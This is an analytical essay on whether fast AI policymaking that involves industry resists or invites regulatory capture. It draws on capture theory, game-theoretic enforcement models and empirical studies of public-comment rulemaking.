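# Does fast AI policymaking with industry at the table resist regulatory capture or invite it?

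## What regulatory capture is and how to recognise it

Regulatory capture happens when an industry, by its own efforts, turns its regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. American scholars developed the idea in the mid-twentieth century, when they accused the commission that supervised the railways, and later other agencies, of siding with the companies. The accusation is now common in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI), which governments have often regulated through quick procedures that involve AI companies, such as promises that companies make at a government's request, codes that they help to draft, supervised trials, short consultations and industry-run bodies. Supporters think that slower procedures would leave a fast-moving technology without rules, or with rules from officials who do not understand it, while critics think that the companies end up writing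 the rules. Judging whether capture has happened in a particular case requires a definition under which the accusation can turn out to be false.

### The definition and the test

Carpenter and Moss (2014) give the most careful definition in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. They say capture occurs when regulation, either as law or as officials apply it, moves "consistently or repeatedly" away from the public interest and towards the industry's, by "the intent and action of the industry itself". A single concession to a company is therefore not capture, and neither is a rule that happens to suit companies. An industry can benefit from regulation because an agency strayed from its mandate or made a mistake, because the industry's interest coincided with the public's, or because a rule that served the public had a profitable side effect.

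Influence alone does not amount to capture either. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, apply a similar definition to AI. Under it, a company that persuades a government to adopt a good policy has influenced the government without capturing it, and a bad policy that no company pushed for is some other kind of failure. They consider some industry participation both inevitable and desirable, because regulators need the companies' technical knowledge. Carpenter (2014) adds in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, a chapter of the same volume, that policy may also match industry wishes because officials are representing the industry as they represent other constituents.

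Carpenter and Moss turn the definition into a test. Anyone who alleges capture must state the public interest at stake, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry's deliberate actions plausibly caused an appreciable part of that shift.

The public interest has to be stated in a way that argument or evidence could overturn. Some theorists would measure it by the repeated decisions of democratic majorities, others by a calculation of costs and benefits, and Carpenter and Moss do not choose between them. In an essay for ProMarket, Carpenter points to a more workable benchmark, the intent of the legislature, which courts already use to review agency decisions. This benchmark works badly for much AI policy because voluntary promises often have no statute behind them. Experts also disagree about what AI rules are for. In 17 interviews, Wei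 and colleagues heard 14 distinct goals, from innovation to community empowerment. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the interviews, so it is the closest to a shared benchmark.

Showing a shift requires comparing two points, such as a draft and a final text, or a statute and the way an agency enforces it. The link to industry action is harder to establish, and most accusations omit it. Carpenter and Moss give the example of an 1892 letter in which the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek abolition of the new federal railway commission. Olney expected the commission to come to share the railways' view as it aged, and to shield them from hostile laws. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture, but it contains only a prediction by a man with a stake in the outcome.

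Capture is hard to prove even in the standard example, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which formerly regulated US airlines. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), an opinion column, cites it as an agency that the airlines took over, and notes that in 40 years it never approved a new trunk carrier (a major long-distance airline). Carpenter and Moss agree that this case probably comes closest to passing their test, but they find that proof that the airlines' own actions caused the policy is hard to find.

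A standard this strict will miss some real capture. Carpenter and Moss accept this because they think false alarms are much more common than missed cases. The standard may miss more in AI than they allow for, since most information about industry influence is private, which Wei and colleagues give as their reason for relying on interviews. A procedure that leaves no drafts or minutes makes capture harder to prove, whether or not it makes capture more likely, so failing to prove capture there is only weak evidence that it did not happen.

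Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when industry influence reduces the net benefit of a regulation but the public is still better off than with no regulation. They call it strong when the public would be better off if the government scrapped or replaced the regulation. Most of the capture their contributors found, in agencies from the Food and Drug Administration to the Department of Transportation, was limited. A finding of capture is therefore not by itself a reason to abolish a regulation.

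### Rules that are too weak and rules that shut rivals out

Capture can push regulation in opposite directions. *Entry-barrier capture* produces rules that burden smaller rivals and protect established firms. Early theorists worried about this kind, among them the economist George Stigler, who held that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit. *Corrosive capture* weakens, delays or removes rules. It can work through lax enforcement, or through a national authority's decision to override stricter local law, as when two federal banking regulators ruled in the 1990s and early 2000s that state mortgage laws did not bind the institutions they supervised. In the conclusion to their volume, Moss and Carpenter judge that the entry-barrier account fits modern regulation less and less well, partly because regulators devoted to a single industry have become rarer.

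Critics of AI policy allege both kinds, sometimes in response to the same behaviour. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's lead adviser on AI, accused the AI developer Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that he blamed the company for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups, which is an entry-barrier charge. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the accusation (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). In 2026 the law professor Zephyr Teachout made the corrosive charge in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law*. She argued that AI companies were announcing that their products might cause catastrophe while asking for a regulator of their own, the cancellation of state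 laws and immunity from the laws against collusion.

In both accounts, companies talk up the danger of their own technology. Sacks thinks they want rules that only they can afford, and Teachout thinks they want to escape the rules that already exist. A request is evidence that an industry acted, but it becomes capture only if policy then changes and the public loses by it. The remedy also depends on which account is right. Loosening the rules is a sensible answer to entry barriers, but if the problem is corrosion, loosening them would complete it.

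Observers can easily mistake a regulation for an entry barrier. The economist W. Kip Viscusi observed in 1992 that large firms had stopped pressing for changes to the US workplace standards on cotton dust once they complied with them. He presumed that they valued the cost of compliance as an obstacle to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia, the many veto points in American lawmaking or broad public support would also explain the firms' silence.

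### How AI companies exert influence

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) is one of several works that treat AI as unusually exposed to regulatory capture. It attributes this exposure to rapid innovation, the knowledge gap between companies and regulators, and the concentration of resources in a few firms. Two studies have tried to map the channels of influence.

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. One was a group interview, so slightly more than 17 people took part. They included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and staff of think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States with a few in Europe. The researchers contacted nobody who then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI models. They showed each interviewee a table of possible channels and asked which mattered most in AI. Wei and colleagues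 list the leading answers:

| Channel | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: steering which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy: lobbying, private meetings, hearings | 13 |
| Academic capture: shaping research through money and access | 10 |
| Information management: withholding or selecting what officials learn | 9 |
| Status: deference to technical or social standing | 7 |
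| Media capture: influence over journalists and coverage | 7 |

Lobbying, the channel the public hears most about, came second. Several other channels work by *information capture*, in which an industry gains influence by controlling the technical information regulators rely on, or by flooding them with it. Interviewees cited the example of OpenAI's decision to disclose less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. Some also counted companies' voluntary safety policies and their 2023 commitments to the White House as agenda-setting, because a company that publishes its own practice first can turn it into the template for regulation. Wei and colleagues add that such announcements need not be harmful.

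Most interviewees did not think that industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI. The majority feared rules that were too weak or absent, and effects on competition came up in only three interviews. One of those three interviewees doubted that companies were seeking regulatory barriers, because their products had not yet succeeded commercially, a reason that no longer holds. Another thought such barriers were irrelevant when a single training run costs a billion dollars.

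These interviews show what informed observers outside the companies believed at one moment, before the United States had any general-purpose AI rules to enforce. The sample was not random, and giving interviewees a list of channels probably raised the count for each one listed. The counts also don't measure how often a channel succeeded. Fifteen mentions of agenda-setting mean only that experts in fifteen interviews thought it important.

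In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) searched 100 news articles for 27 mechanisms of capture in five groups: direct influence on policy, conflicting roles such as the revolving door between government and industry, market influence, elusion of law, and influence on public debate and knowledge. Two researchers labelled each article separately and then settled their differences by discussion. They counted 249 instances. The most common involved the framing of public debate, where the leading narrative was that regulation stifles innovation, and the evasion or strained reading of existing law on matters such as privacy, copyright and competition.

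The totals depend heavily on which articles the researchers included. They took 25 from a pool they had collected for its relevance to regulation and capture, and the other 75 from a systematic search of Reuters coverage around the EU AI Act negotiations and three international AI summits. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the hand-collected articles and 3% of the Reuters ones. Labelling also took considerable judgement. Before discussion, the two readers had chosen identical mechanisms for only 21 articles and had no mechanisms in common for 35.

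The larger difficulty is what counts as an "instance". Birhane and colleagues treat any tactic that can enable capture as a mechanism, including hype about a product or disregard of a privacy law. But a wholly independent regulator may still fine a company that breaks a privacy law. Carpenter and Moss's test would require evidence that policy moved, and Birhane and colleagues state that they measured neither the extent of capture nor its causes. Their counts don't support their call to treat the situation as an emergency. The study does supply a catalogue of things to look for, and evidence that officials often repeat the industry's arguments. Carpenter and Moss would call this cultural capture only if companies had set out to create the agreement for their own gain and the public had lost by it.

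### Fast procedures and industry participation

The procedures in dispute differ in who writes the rules and who enforces them. Under *self-regulation*, an industry writes and enforces its own rules. Under *co-regulation*, the industry writes or applies detailed rules, while a law or a public authority can approve, reject or enforce them. A *voluntary commitment* is a public promise by companies, usually at a government's prompting, that carries no legal penalty of its own. A *multistakeholder code* is a set of detailed rules that companies, civil society groups and academics draft together. In a *regulatory sandbox*, firms test products under a regulator's supervision, often with relaxed rules. The main American comparison is *notice and comment*, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, takes written comments and must consider them. Any of the lighter arrangements may have a *legal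 backstop*, a binding rule or penalty that applies if the voluntary or industry-written rule fails.

A procedure is fast if it produces a working text in weeks or months, usually by shortening or skipping the stages at which outsiders can object. It is industry-inclusive if companies do more than members of the public may, such as drafting the rules, policing them or seeing them early. A procedure can have one property without the other. A government can issue an emergency order without consulting any company, and a standards committee full of company engineers can deliberate for years. But fast procedures do tend to include fewer participants. Wei and colleagues note that wider participation can slow policy down, and the people officials can consult at a week's notice are mostly those with staff paid to answer, which favours the companies.

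Haste and company involvement can separately damage a rule's *legitimacy* and a regulator's *independence*. A rule loses legitimacy when the public no longer has good reason to accept it, because of who took part, how openly officials made it or how well it works. A regulator loses independence when it can no longer decide against the industry, perhaps because it relies on the companies for its facts. An agency that drafts strict rules behind closed doors may stay independent but lose legitimacy, while an open forum where every interest is represented may look legitimate even though the regulator depends on the companies for every technical judgement. One proposed remedy, tripartism, would give public interest groups the same information and seat at the table as the regulator and the firm, so that they can challenge both. Losing legitimacy or independence is not capture in itself, but a regulator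 without independence is poorly equipped to resist capture.

Four questions, asked of any such procedure, bring out most of the evidence that Carpenter and Moss's test calls for:

1. Who wrote or saw the text before the public did? One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees, a think-tank executive, thought the stage before any draft exists potentially the most important, because it fixes what the law will look like.
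2. What changed in the text, and for whose benefit? Lighter duties for everyone point towards corrosion, and costs that only the largest firms can carry point towards an entry barrier.
3. What happens to a company that refuses the rule or breaks it? Without a legal backstop, the companies can undo afterwards whatever they failed to win in the drafting.
4. Who outside the companies and the government can check? If nobody can, then nobody can establish either capture or its absence.

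## The arguments for and against speed and industry participation

People who disagree about fast policymaking with industry participation usually disagree about what makes an industry powerful. Short deadlines and early access to drafts add to power that comes from organisation and staff, but they can reduce power that comes from the absence of rules or from officials' ignorance. Some critics think the procedure hardly matters, because large firms will turn any AI rule against their rivals. Others think the result depends on who else takes part and what penalties the regulator can impose if needed.

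### Organised companies and short deadlines

Stigler's 1971 article treats regulation as a product that governments supply and industries buy. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, list the benefits available: subsidies, barriers to new competitors, limits on substitute products, and control over prices. Stigler thought firms would usually prefer barriers to subsidies, because they would have to share a subsidy with every newcomer. In return, firms provide campaign contributions, fundraising and jobs for party members.

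The industry has more influence over regulation than the public because its interests are concentrated. A rule worth millions to each of five companies may cost each citizen a few dollars, so every company has a reason to employ people to track the rule, while a citizen has almost no reason to read it. Politicians who side with the industry gain its support and lose few votes, so capture can happen without bribery.

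Stigler had limited evidence for his theory that industries acquire regulation to keep competitors out. He found that in the 1930s American states set stricter limits on truck weights where railways ran short routes, on which trucks could compete with them. Carpenter has suggested, and Carrigan and Coglianese repeat, that safety could explain this pattern, since sparsely populated states have longer rail routes and heavy trucks endanger fewer people there. Within a few years of Stigler's article, the United States had also begun to deregulate airlines, trucking and natural gas, which his theory does not easily explain.

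Later economists narrowed the claim. In Sam Peltzman's 1976 version, regulators seek support from every group that can offer it. According to an essay in ProMarket (2021), the part of the claim that survives is that officials will always hear the industry, while other interests must organise and apply pressure to be heard. Even this narrower claim casts doubt on fast procedures, because organising takes time.

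Companies can also prevail by exhausting everyone else. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, examined how the US Environmental Protection Agency makes rules on pollution and toxic chemicals. By law, the agency must consider everything it receives during notice and comment, with no limit on length or complexity, whereas courts restrict the length of briefs and the time for argument. Wagner calls the agency's lack of limits "filter failure". A company with enough money can send reports, letters and legal threats from before the first draft until after the final rule, and each one makes taking part more expensive for everybody. The dispute also moves into technical details that a public interest group cannot easily explain to its donors. With higher costs and less reason to stay, the group eventually leaves, and officials are left with only the industry's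 facts and its threat to sue.

This can happen even when officials are honest and determined to resist, and even when the companies don't intend it. Without that intent, it would not meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, though the public would be no better off. Wagner argues that the effect is worse when time is short, because hurried staff may be relieved to let the industry write the rule. She bases this mainly on how the procedure works, though she and two colleagues also looked for the effect in the public record of air-pollution rules.

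A short deadline can keep small organisations from replying fully to a draft AI rule, and so can a longer one if companies use the extra time to file more material. Suppose a competent reply takes any organisation 200 hours. A large developer's policy staff can spend 800 hours a week on it, while a charity has one person who can spend 20. If the government allows two weeks, the developer needs an eighth of its available hours, but the charity can do only a fifth of the work. If the government allows twelve weeks, the charity has 240 hours and can finish. But if the companies use the extra weeks to file material that takes another 400 hours to read and answer, the charity needs 600 hours, or 30 weeks, and again cannot finish in time.

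So a longer deadline helps outsiders only if something also limits what companies can file. Grants to outsiders would help too. In the two-week case, the charity could finish on time if a grant paid for four more people like the first.

Meeting regulators in person adds to the advantage. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) reports Robert Kagan's study of the agency that ran the US wage and price freeze of 1971. Applicants who argued their case face to face were twice as likely to get an accommodating response as those who wrote. This held for small businesses, giant corporations and unions alike, so the benefit goes to any applicant who gets a meeting.

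### Delay, ignorance and private lobbying

Slow procedures can also benefit an industry that dislikes regulation, since it has what it wants while no rule exists and each month of consultation prolongs that. Ayres and Braithwaite describe the same incentive in enforcement, where a company that expects to negotiate over compliance has a reason to delay complying, because negotiation postpones the cost and may win concessions. Companies that can delay a rule indefinitely have achieved corrosive capture, even if the rule's text never changes.

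The technology also changes while officials deliberate. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, summarise two versions of this argument. The "pacing problem" is that legal institutions cannot keep up with technical change. The "Collingridge dilemma", from a 1980 book by David Collingridge, is that governments can steer a technology easily only while its effects are uncertain. Once the effects are clear, the technology is entrenched and expensive to change.

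The dilemma favours rules that officials can easily revise, and a code or a supervised trial is easier to revise than a statute. It doesn't by itself favour speed. Carvão and colleagues warn that detailed early rules may lock mistaken assumptions into law. But heavy procedure can defeat its own purpose. *Law Proofing the Future* describes how American rulemaking has accumulated so many requirements that agencies increasingly avoid it and turn to guidance documents and informal enforcement. The public has less say in those than in rulemaking.

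Officials also need to know what the companies know, and friendly contact is one way to find out. Braithwaite watched inspections of coal mines and nursing homes. Safety directors and head nurses often took the inspector aside to point out dangers that head office had refused to pay to correct, and asked the inspector to insist on a fix. Inspectors who arrived as tough enforcers learned little. Regular contact lets officials find the employees who want stricter standards. Safety staff at AI companies may help officials in the same way, although they can also use the contact to present the company's case.

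Finally, companies lobby whether or not a government invites them. Wagner describes telephone calls, meetings and letters at every stage of American rulemaking, most of which ordinary citizens never see. If officials publish drafts and let critics attend drafting sessions, some of that lobbying becomes visible and others can respond to it.

Open drafting won't end private lobbying, however. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, cite a press report that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told President Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. The public learned of the call from journalists. Open drafting therefore exposes lobbying only to the extent that officials make the decision in the open forum. A company gives up little by attending if it can get a president or minister to reconsider the result.

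### The claim that AI rules protect the largest firms

Some critics expect any rule written specifically for AI to favour the largest companies, however carefully a government consults. Sacks made this charge against Anthropic in 2025. In November of that year Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, wrote on social media that people seeking regulatory capture were using dubious studies to frighten the public and get open models regulated out of existence. Developers publish open models for anyone to download and run. Meta had published several, so it had a stake in the question.

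Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, makes the argument at length in *Law Proofing the Future*. He combines Stigler's theory with the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that officials cannot gather the scattered, changing knowledge that good detailed rules would require. He argues that legislators who act early will therefore guess, and that the best-organised companies will guide their guesses. He wants courts to apply the general law of injury, contract, fraud and crime to AI, and legislatures to add new rules rarely.

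Two mechanisms support the argument. First, many compliance costs are fixed, so they take a larger share of a small developer's revenue. If an audit costs $2 million (an invented figure), a developer with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.02% of it, and one with $10 million spends 20%. Second, some rules may be impossible for developers of open models to follow. A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor users and withdraw the model, but a developer can't recall published copies. A rule requiring developers to be able to withdraw their models would therefore prohibit open release, even if it didn't mention it.

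Lawmakers can limit the first effect by exempting small firms. Ramzanali and Lenhart note that the frontier AI laws in California and New York place their duties on the largest developers. Such an exemption does not help open models that a large developer publishes. The largest companies also disagree about regulation. When Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-run AI regulator in 2026, the chief executives of OpenAI, SpaceX and Microsoft praised the idea, but Zuckerberg reportedly opposed a national regulator. The claim that large firms want regulation as a shield does not explain why the head of one of the largest would oppose it.

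Dickinson's alternative also has a weakness, because officials can stretch old laws as well as apply them. Ramzanali and Lenhart use the term "regulatory debt" for the problems that build up when governments rely on laws written for other purposes. In one of their examples, the Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic suspend its newest models. The restriction ended within weeks after informal negotiations, so general law left plenty of room for private bargaining in that case. Courts mostly act after the harm, and only when somebody can afford to sue.

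Stigler's legacy does not settle the matter either. ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) acknowledges overwhelming evidence of political distortion, but argues that regulation is only sometimes worse than the problem it is meant to fix. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, also takes capture seriously, but rejects Trump's view that AI needs no regulation. He warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI as well.

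### A game between a regulator and a firm

Ayres and Braithwaite look for a way to keep the benefits of contact between officials and companies while removing the opportunity for capture. Their model, first published in 1991, extends a game that the political scientist John Scholz devised in 1984. A firm can comply in good faith by serving the purpose of a rule, or it can evade the rule. An agency can be strict and enforce every detail, or it can be flexible and overlook technical breaches by firms that serve the rule's purpose.

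The scores below are invented for illustration, but they keep the order the model requires. The agency's score represents the rule's public benefit and excludes the firm's profits.

| | Agency is flexible | Agency is strict |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm complies in good faith** | Firm 4, agency 4 | Firm 0, agency 6 |
| **Firm evades** | Firm 6, agency 0 | Firm 3, agency 3 |

The firm always scores more by evading. It gets 6 instead of 4 if the agency is flexible, and 3 instead of 0 if the agency is strict. The agency, likewise, always scores more by being strict. If they meet only once, each ends up with 3, although both could have had 4. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

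The result can change when the agency and the firm meet repeatedly. Suppose the agency plays "tit-for-tat": it starts flexible, turns strict when the firm evades, and becomes flexible again when the firm complies. A firm that switches to evasion gains 2 points at once, then scores 3 instead of 4 in every later meeting. The firm therefore does at least as well by complying if it expects, on average, two or more further meetings.

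But lasting contact also makes capture possible. A 1986 study of 96 Australian agencies, by Braithwaite and Peter Grabosky, found that regulators prosecuted less when they oversaw few companies or a single industry, when the same inspectors kept returning, and when many inspectors had worked in the industry. A regulator of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, would probably meet all these conditions. Either productive cooperation or capture would explain the study's findings. The usual precautions against capture, such as rotating inspectors and narrowing their discretion, also weaken cooperation.

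Ayres and Braithwaite represent capture by a number, α, between 0 and 1. It is the weight that the agency gives to the firm's score when it judges an outcome:

agency's own valuation = (1 − α) × public score + α × firm's score

The firm raises α by lobbying, which includes briefings and friendships as well as bribes. In the illustration, being strict with a compliant firm is worth 6 to an agency with no sympathy for it, but only 6 × (1 − α) to one with some. Once α passes one third, this falls below 4, and the agency prefers to stay flexible. Tolerating an evader is worth 0 to an unsympathetic agency and 6 × α to a sympathetic one. Once α passes one half, this exceeds 3, and the agency prefers to let the firm cheat. Ayres and Braithwaite distinguish three kinds of capture by where the game starts and where it ends:

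- **Inefficient capture** turns cooperation into tolerated evasion. The firm's score rises from 4 to 6 and the public's falls from 4 to 0, so the total drops from 8 to 6.
- **Zero-sum capture** turns mutual hostility into tolerated evasion. The firm goes from 3 to 6 and the public from 3 to 0. The total stays at 6 with these scores, but Ayres and Braithwaite expect that in cases such as pollution the public would usually lose more than the firm gained.
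- **Efficient capture** turns mutual hostility into cooperation, and both scores rise from 3 to 4. It occurs here when α lies between one third and one half. The agency then spares firms that comply and still punishes those that evade, so the firm does better by complying.

Carpenter and Moss would not call efficient capture "capture", since the public gains from it. The example shows that an official who ignores a company's costs regulates badly, while one who gives them too much weight stops regulating. But a firm has little reason to stop lobbying at the level that helps the public. If the official gives its costs a weight above one half, the firm can score 6 instead of 4, and it will lobby for that weight if the extra lobbying costs less than the gain.

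### A third player

Ayres and Braithwaite's version of tripartism gives a public interest group information, a seat at the negotiating table, and the same right to sue or prosecute as the agency. If the agency tolerates evasion, the group can go to court and enforce the rules strictly itself, so the firm has to capture both the agency and the group.

Suppose that capturing one body takes 1.5 points off the firm's score per meeting. Capturing the agency alone raises a compliant firm's score from 4 to 6 before that deduction, so the firm comes out ahead. Capturing the group as well raises the deduction to 3 points, which is more than the 2 points the firm gains. In practice, some activists would not accept a bribe of any size. Ayres and Braithwaite doubt that any company would be foolish enough to offer one to the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader.

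The group can spoil cooperation as well as protect it. It shares the agency's scores, so it can gain by attacking a firm that complies. Ayres and Braithwaite reply that exclusion causes much of this zeal. A group that cannot see whether a firm is complying always attacks, because attacking scores higher in either case. A group that has the information and expects to meet the firm again can play tit-for-tat. The evidence for this is limited, and one study suggests the opposite. Scholz found that enforcement of workplace safety rules worked less well in American states where workers filed more complaints. Ayres and Braithwaite answer that poor enforcement may have caused the complaints, and that a right to complain is much less than a seat at the table.

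The third player can also be captured, since a company may buy its leaders, or the leaders may put their political careers ahead of their members. Weakness seems to be a more common problem than capture. Ayres and Braithwaite cite Joseph Rees's 1988 study of an American programme in which joint committees of workers and managers inspected their own workplaces. The committees settled most problems quickly, but in serious disputes managers sometimes announced the decision and workers deferred to them.

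Their remedy is to make the group's position contestable. Its members see the same information as its leaders, rival groups can compete for the seat, and the state withdraws the seat from a group that loses its support. They also accept that tripartism will fail if the weaker party has no base of power or knowledge, so the state may have to pay for technical advisers. The critique *Self‐interest and responsive regulation* argues that this still underrates the subtle influence of interest groups and is unlikely to make regulation serve the general welfare.

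Ayres and Braithwaite call the case for their model purely theoretical, and they designed the model for enforcing rules that a legislature has already settled. They say writing rules would need wider participation than a single group can provide. Many of the disputed AI procedures are used to write rules as well as apply them. For those procedures, the model supports giving outsiders information and a seat, but it does not show that one seat is enough.

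### Penalties and the legal backstop

The game also assumes that the agency can be strict. If it cannot, the right-hand column of the table drops out, and the firm scores 6 by evading and 4 by complying, however often the two sides meet. A government that relies on a voluntary commitment it cannot legally enforce is in that position, unless bad publicity or fear of a future law deters the firm from breaking it.

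Ayres and Braithwaite recommend an enforcement pyramid, in which a regulator begins with persuasion and can move to harsher steps. In their example, these are warning letters, civil fines, criminal prosecution, licence suspension and permanent revocation. The regulator moves up when a firm resists and back down when it cooperates. Persuasion should resolve most cases because firms know the harsher penalties are available. A single drastic penalty does not have this effect. If a regulator's only power is to take a television station off the air, the station knows the regulator will almost never use it.

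A second pyramid applies to a whole industry. Its lowest level is self-regulation. The next is "enforced self-regulation", a form of co-regulation in which firms write their own rules and a public authority approves them, then enforces them if the firms do not. The top levels are rules that the government writes itself, with penalties that are discretionary at first and automatic at the highest level. The threat of moving up gives trade associations a reason to discipline their members. Ayres and Braithwaite conclude that self-regulation is less likely to work if a government gives up its toughest options. Ramzanali and Lenhart make a similar argument about the body that polices American stockbrokers, which they think works only because it rests on federal law and a government agency oversees it.

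The Australian study offers some support. It identified a group of agencies that hardly ever used their enormous powers, such as the power to close a business or refuse to allow a product on the market. But Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledge that the data cannot show whether these agencies achieved their goals. An agency that never punishes anyone looks the same whether companies obey it or have captured it, unless outsiders have the agency's information. A backstop also doesn't end the contest over the rules, because companies can lobby the legislature against the statute that would create it.

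### What each argument predicts

A single case can fit several of these arguments. If officials draft a code quickly with companies and it turns out weak, the reason could be that haste invited capture, or only that the code lacked a backstop. Comparing the code with a slow procedure on a similar subject, or with a quick one that carried penalties, helps to separate these explanations.

| Argument | What to expect if it is right | What would count against it |
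|---|---|---|
| Speed and participation invite capture | Companies see drafts first, and later drafts lighten their duties. Critics arrive late or drop out. Slower procedures produce stricter rules. | Quick drafts become stricter after companies comment, or slow procedures are just as lopsided. |
| Speed and participation resist capture | Quick procedures create working duties while slow ones stall or go out of date. Companies lobby privately for delay. | Quick texts require only what companies were already doing. |
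| AI regulation itself protects large firms | The largest companies support binding rules. Small firms and developers of open models oppose them, and lose ground afterwards. | The largest companies fight the rules, or exemptions protect smaller ones. |
| The design decides | Results follow from penalties and from whether outsiders have information and funds. Speed alone explains little. | Promises without a backstop hold for years, or well-resourced outsiders make no difference. |

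## How slower procedures fare: public comment, negotiated rules and technical standards

A quick AI code that favours companies counts against speed only if slower procedures favour them less. American agencies usually make binding rules through notice and comment, and researchers have spent decades measuring who gets their way in that process. Agencies have also tried negotiating draft rules with industry and campaign groups. Expert committees are writing technical standards for the EU's AI Act, and their work ran so late that lawmakers postponed part of the Act.

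### Who gets a rule changed through public comment

*A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) is the best-known evidence that notice and comment favours companies. It analysed more than 30 American rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001, and found that only comments from businesses influenced the final rules. Businesses' influence grew as their share of the comments rose. Studies from 1998 and 2002 had found little sign of such an advantage.

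This influence need not be capture, since businesses may know more about how a rule would work in practice. In a 2024 survey, 115 former officials of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said they valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations. Companies can more easily afford to produce such comments.

Many of the changes commenters win are also small. Shapiro's *When Will They Listen?* found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised about rules with large economic effects. Requests to clarify the wording succeeded more than half the time, but requests to change the policy succeeded significantly less often. Agencies wrote their most detailed replies to objections about a rule's legal basis but rarely changed the policy in response.

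A long reply from an agency is poor evidence that a comment had any effect. American agencies publish each final rule with a preamble that discusses the comments, followed by the legally binding text. In *Hearing, Not Heeding*, Love (2026) used text-analysis software to track changes in the binding text of 854 federal rules issued from 2017 to 2023. About two-thirds of the agencies' citations to comments came with no responsive change to that text. Agencies regularly cited comments they then rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups.

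Love's explanation is that agencies expect lawsuits in which a court will ask whether they considered the objections. Companies and other organised groups prepare for the same lawsuits. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) describes research in which individuals mostly joined mass campaigns that contained little new information, while organised interests sent very long comments that seemed designed to put material on the record for litigation.

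Love's result slightly weakens the charge of business bias, since well-funded groups often got only a reply. Still, about a third of the citations did come with a change, and counting changes doesn't measure their value, since altering one definition may save a company more than a dozen clarifications would.

*DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark for AI tools that help people comment on draft rules, includes a sample of 1,000 comments, each matched to a provision in the draft and final versions of a rule. According to a language model's classification, the final rule took new wording from the comment in 13.8% of cases, the agency met the commenter's concern in its own words in 15.8%, and it rejected the suggestion in 35.4%. In the rest, the comment and the provision shared only a topic. A human checker confirmed 80% of the cases classified as taking new wording from the comment, so the figures are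 approximate, but they fit Love's finding that most comments change nothing.

Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, gathered 786,197 comments to the EPA and divided the agency's rules into individual requirements. Most of the revisions between draft and final rule affected requirements that no commenter had addressed. The agency must have made those changes for other reasons, perhaps because its staff caught their own mistakes or because someone persuaded them without writing a comment.

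Lobbyists can influence rules both before and after the comment period. Yackee (2012), in *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying*, examines off-the-record conversations before an agency publishes a draft, when lobbyists can shape the proposal or keep the subject off the agenda. Later, the White House budget office reviews many important rules. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied more than 1,500 rules reviewed there. Rules were more likely to change during this review when only business groups lobbied, but the study found no such association when only public interest groups did.

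Richard Pierce, an American law professor, was harsher in The Regulatory Review's *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms*, arguing that the procedure "invariably" causes delay and bias towards those firms. He cited research on 90 EPA rules, in which regulated firms sent most of the detailed comments and dominated the informal meetings. "Invariably" is too strong for the evidence, and Yackee and Yackee, who found the bias towards business, are among the scholars who have questioned whether procedure slows agencies down as much as critics say.

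### What commenters sent on AI

These studies cover pollution, workplaces and transport more than AI. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of information capture, as Wagner describes it, in public comments on AI. From 208 search results in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, the study kept 40 proposed rules and requests for information, from ten agencies, that dealt closely with AI and had led to some government response.

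The 40 received 13,698 comments. The researchers removed comments shorter than two pages, duplicates from mass campaigns, and attachments beyond the first, which left 2,664. They then used a language model to extract each sentence that cited a source, and the source itself. They checked the model against 101 comments they had labelled by hand. About 80% of the citations it extracted were correct, and it found 81% to 90% of the ones they had marked.

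They then estimated how many citations each type of commenter would include in a comment of average length. Their model gives these figures:

| Type of commenter | Citations in a comment of average length | Compared with a business |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | 2.5 | 0.6 times |
| Business | 4.0 | – |
| Trade association or coalition | 6.7 | 1.7 times |
| Government body | 8.6 | 2.2 times |
| Civil society organisation | 9.3 | 2.3 times |
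| University | 9.6 | 2.4 times |

Businesses mostly cited websites. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate, and trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the business rate. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies and their associations divide the work, with companies speaking from their own experience and associations making the legal arguments. Businesses did not cite their own work more than others did, although the researchers had expected them to, as the food industry had in an earlier study of public health consultations. A group of 38 organisations, including companies, universities and civil society groups, made 55% of all the citations to a commenter's own work.

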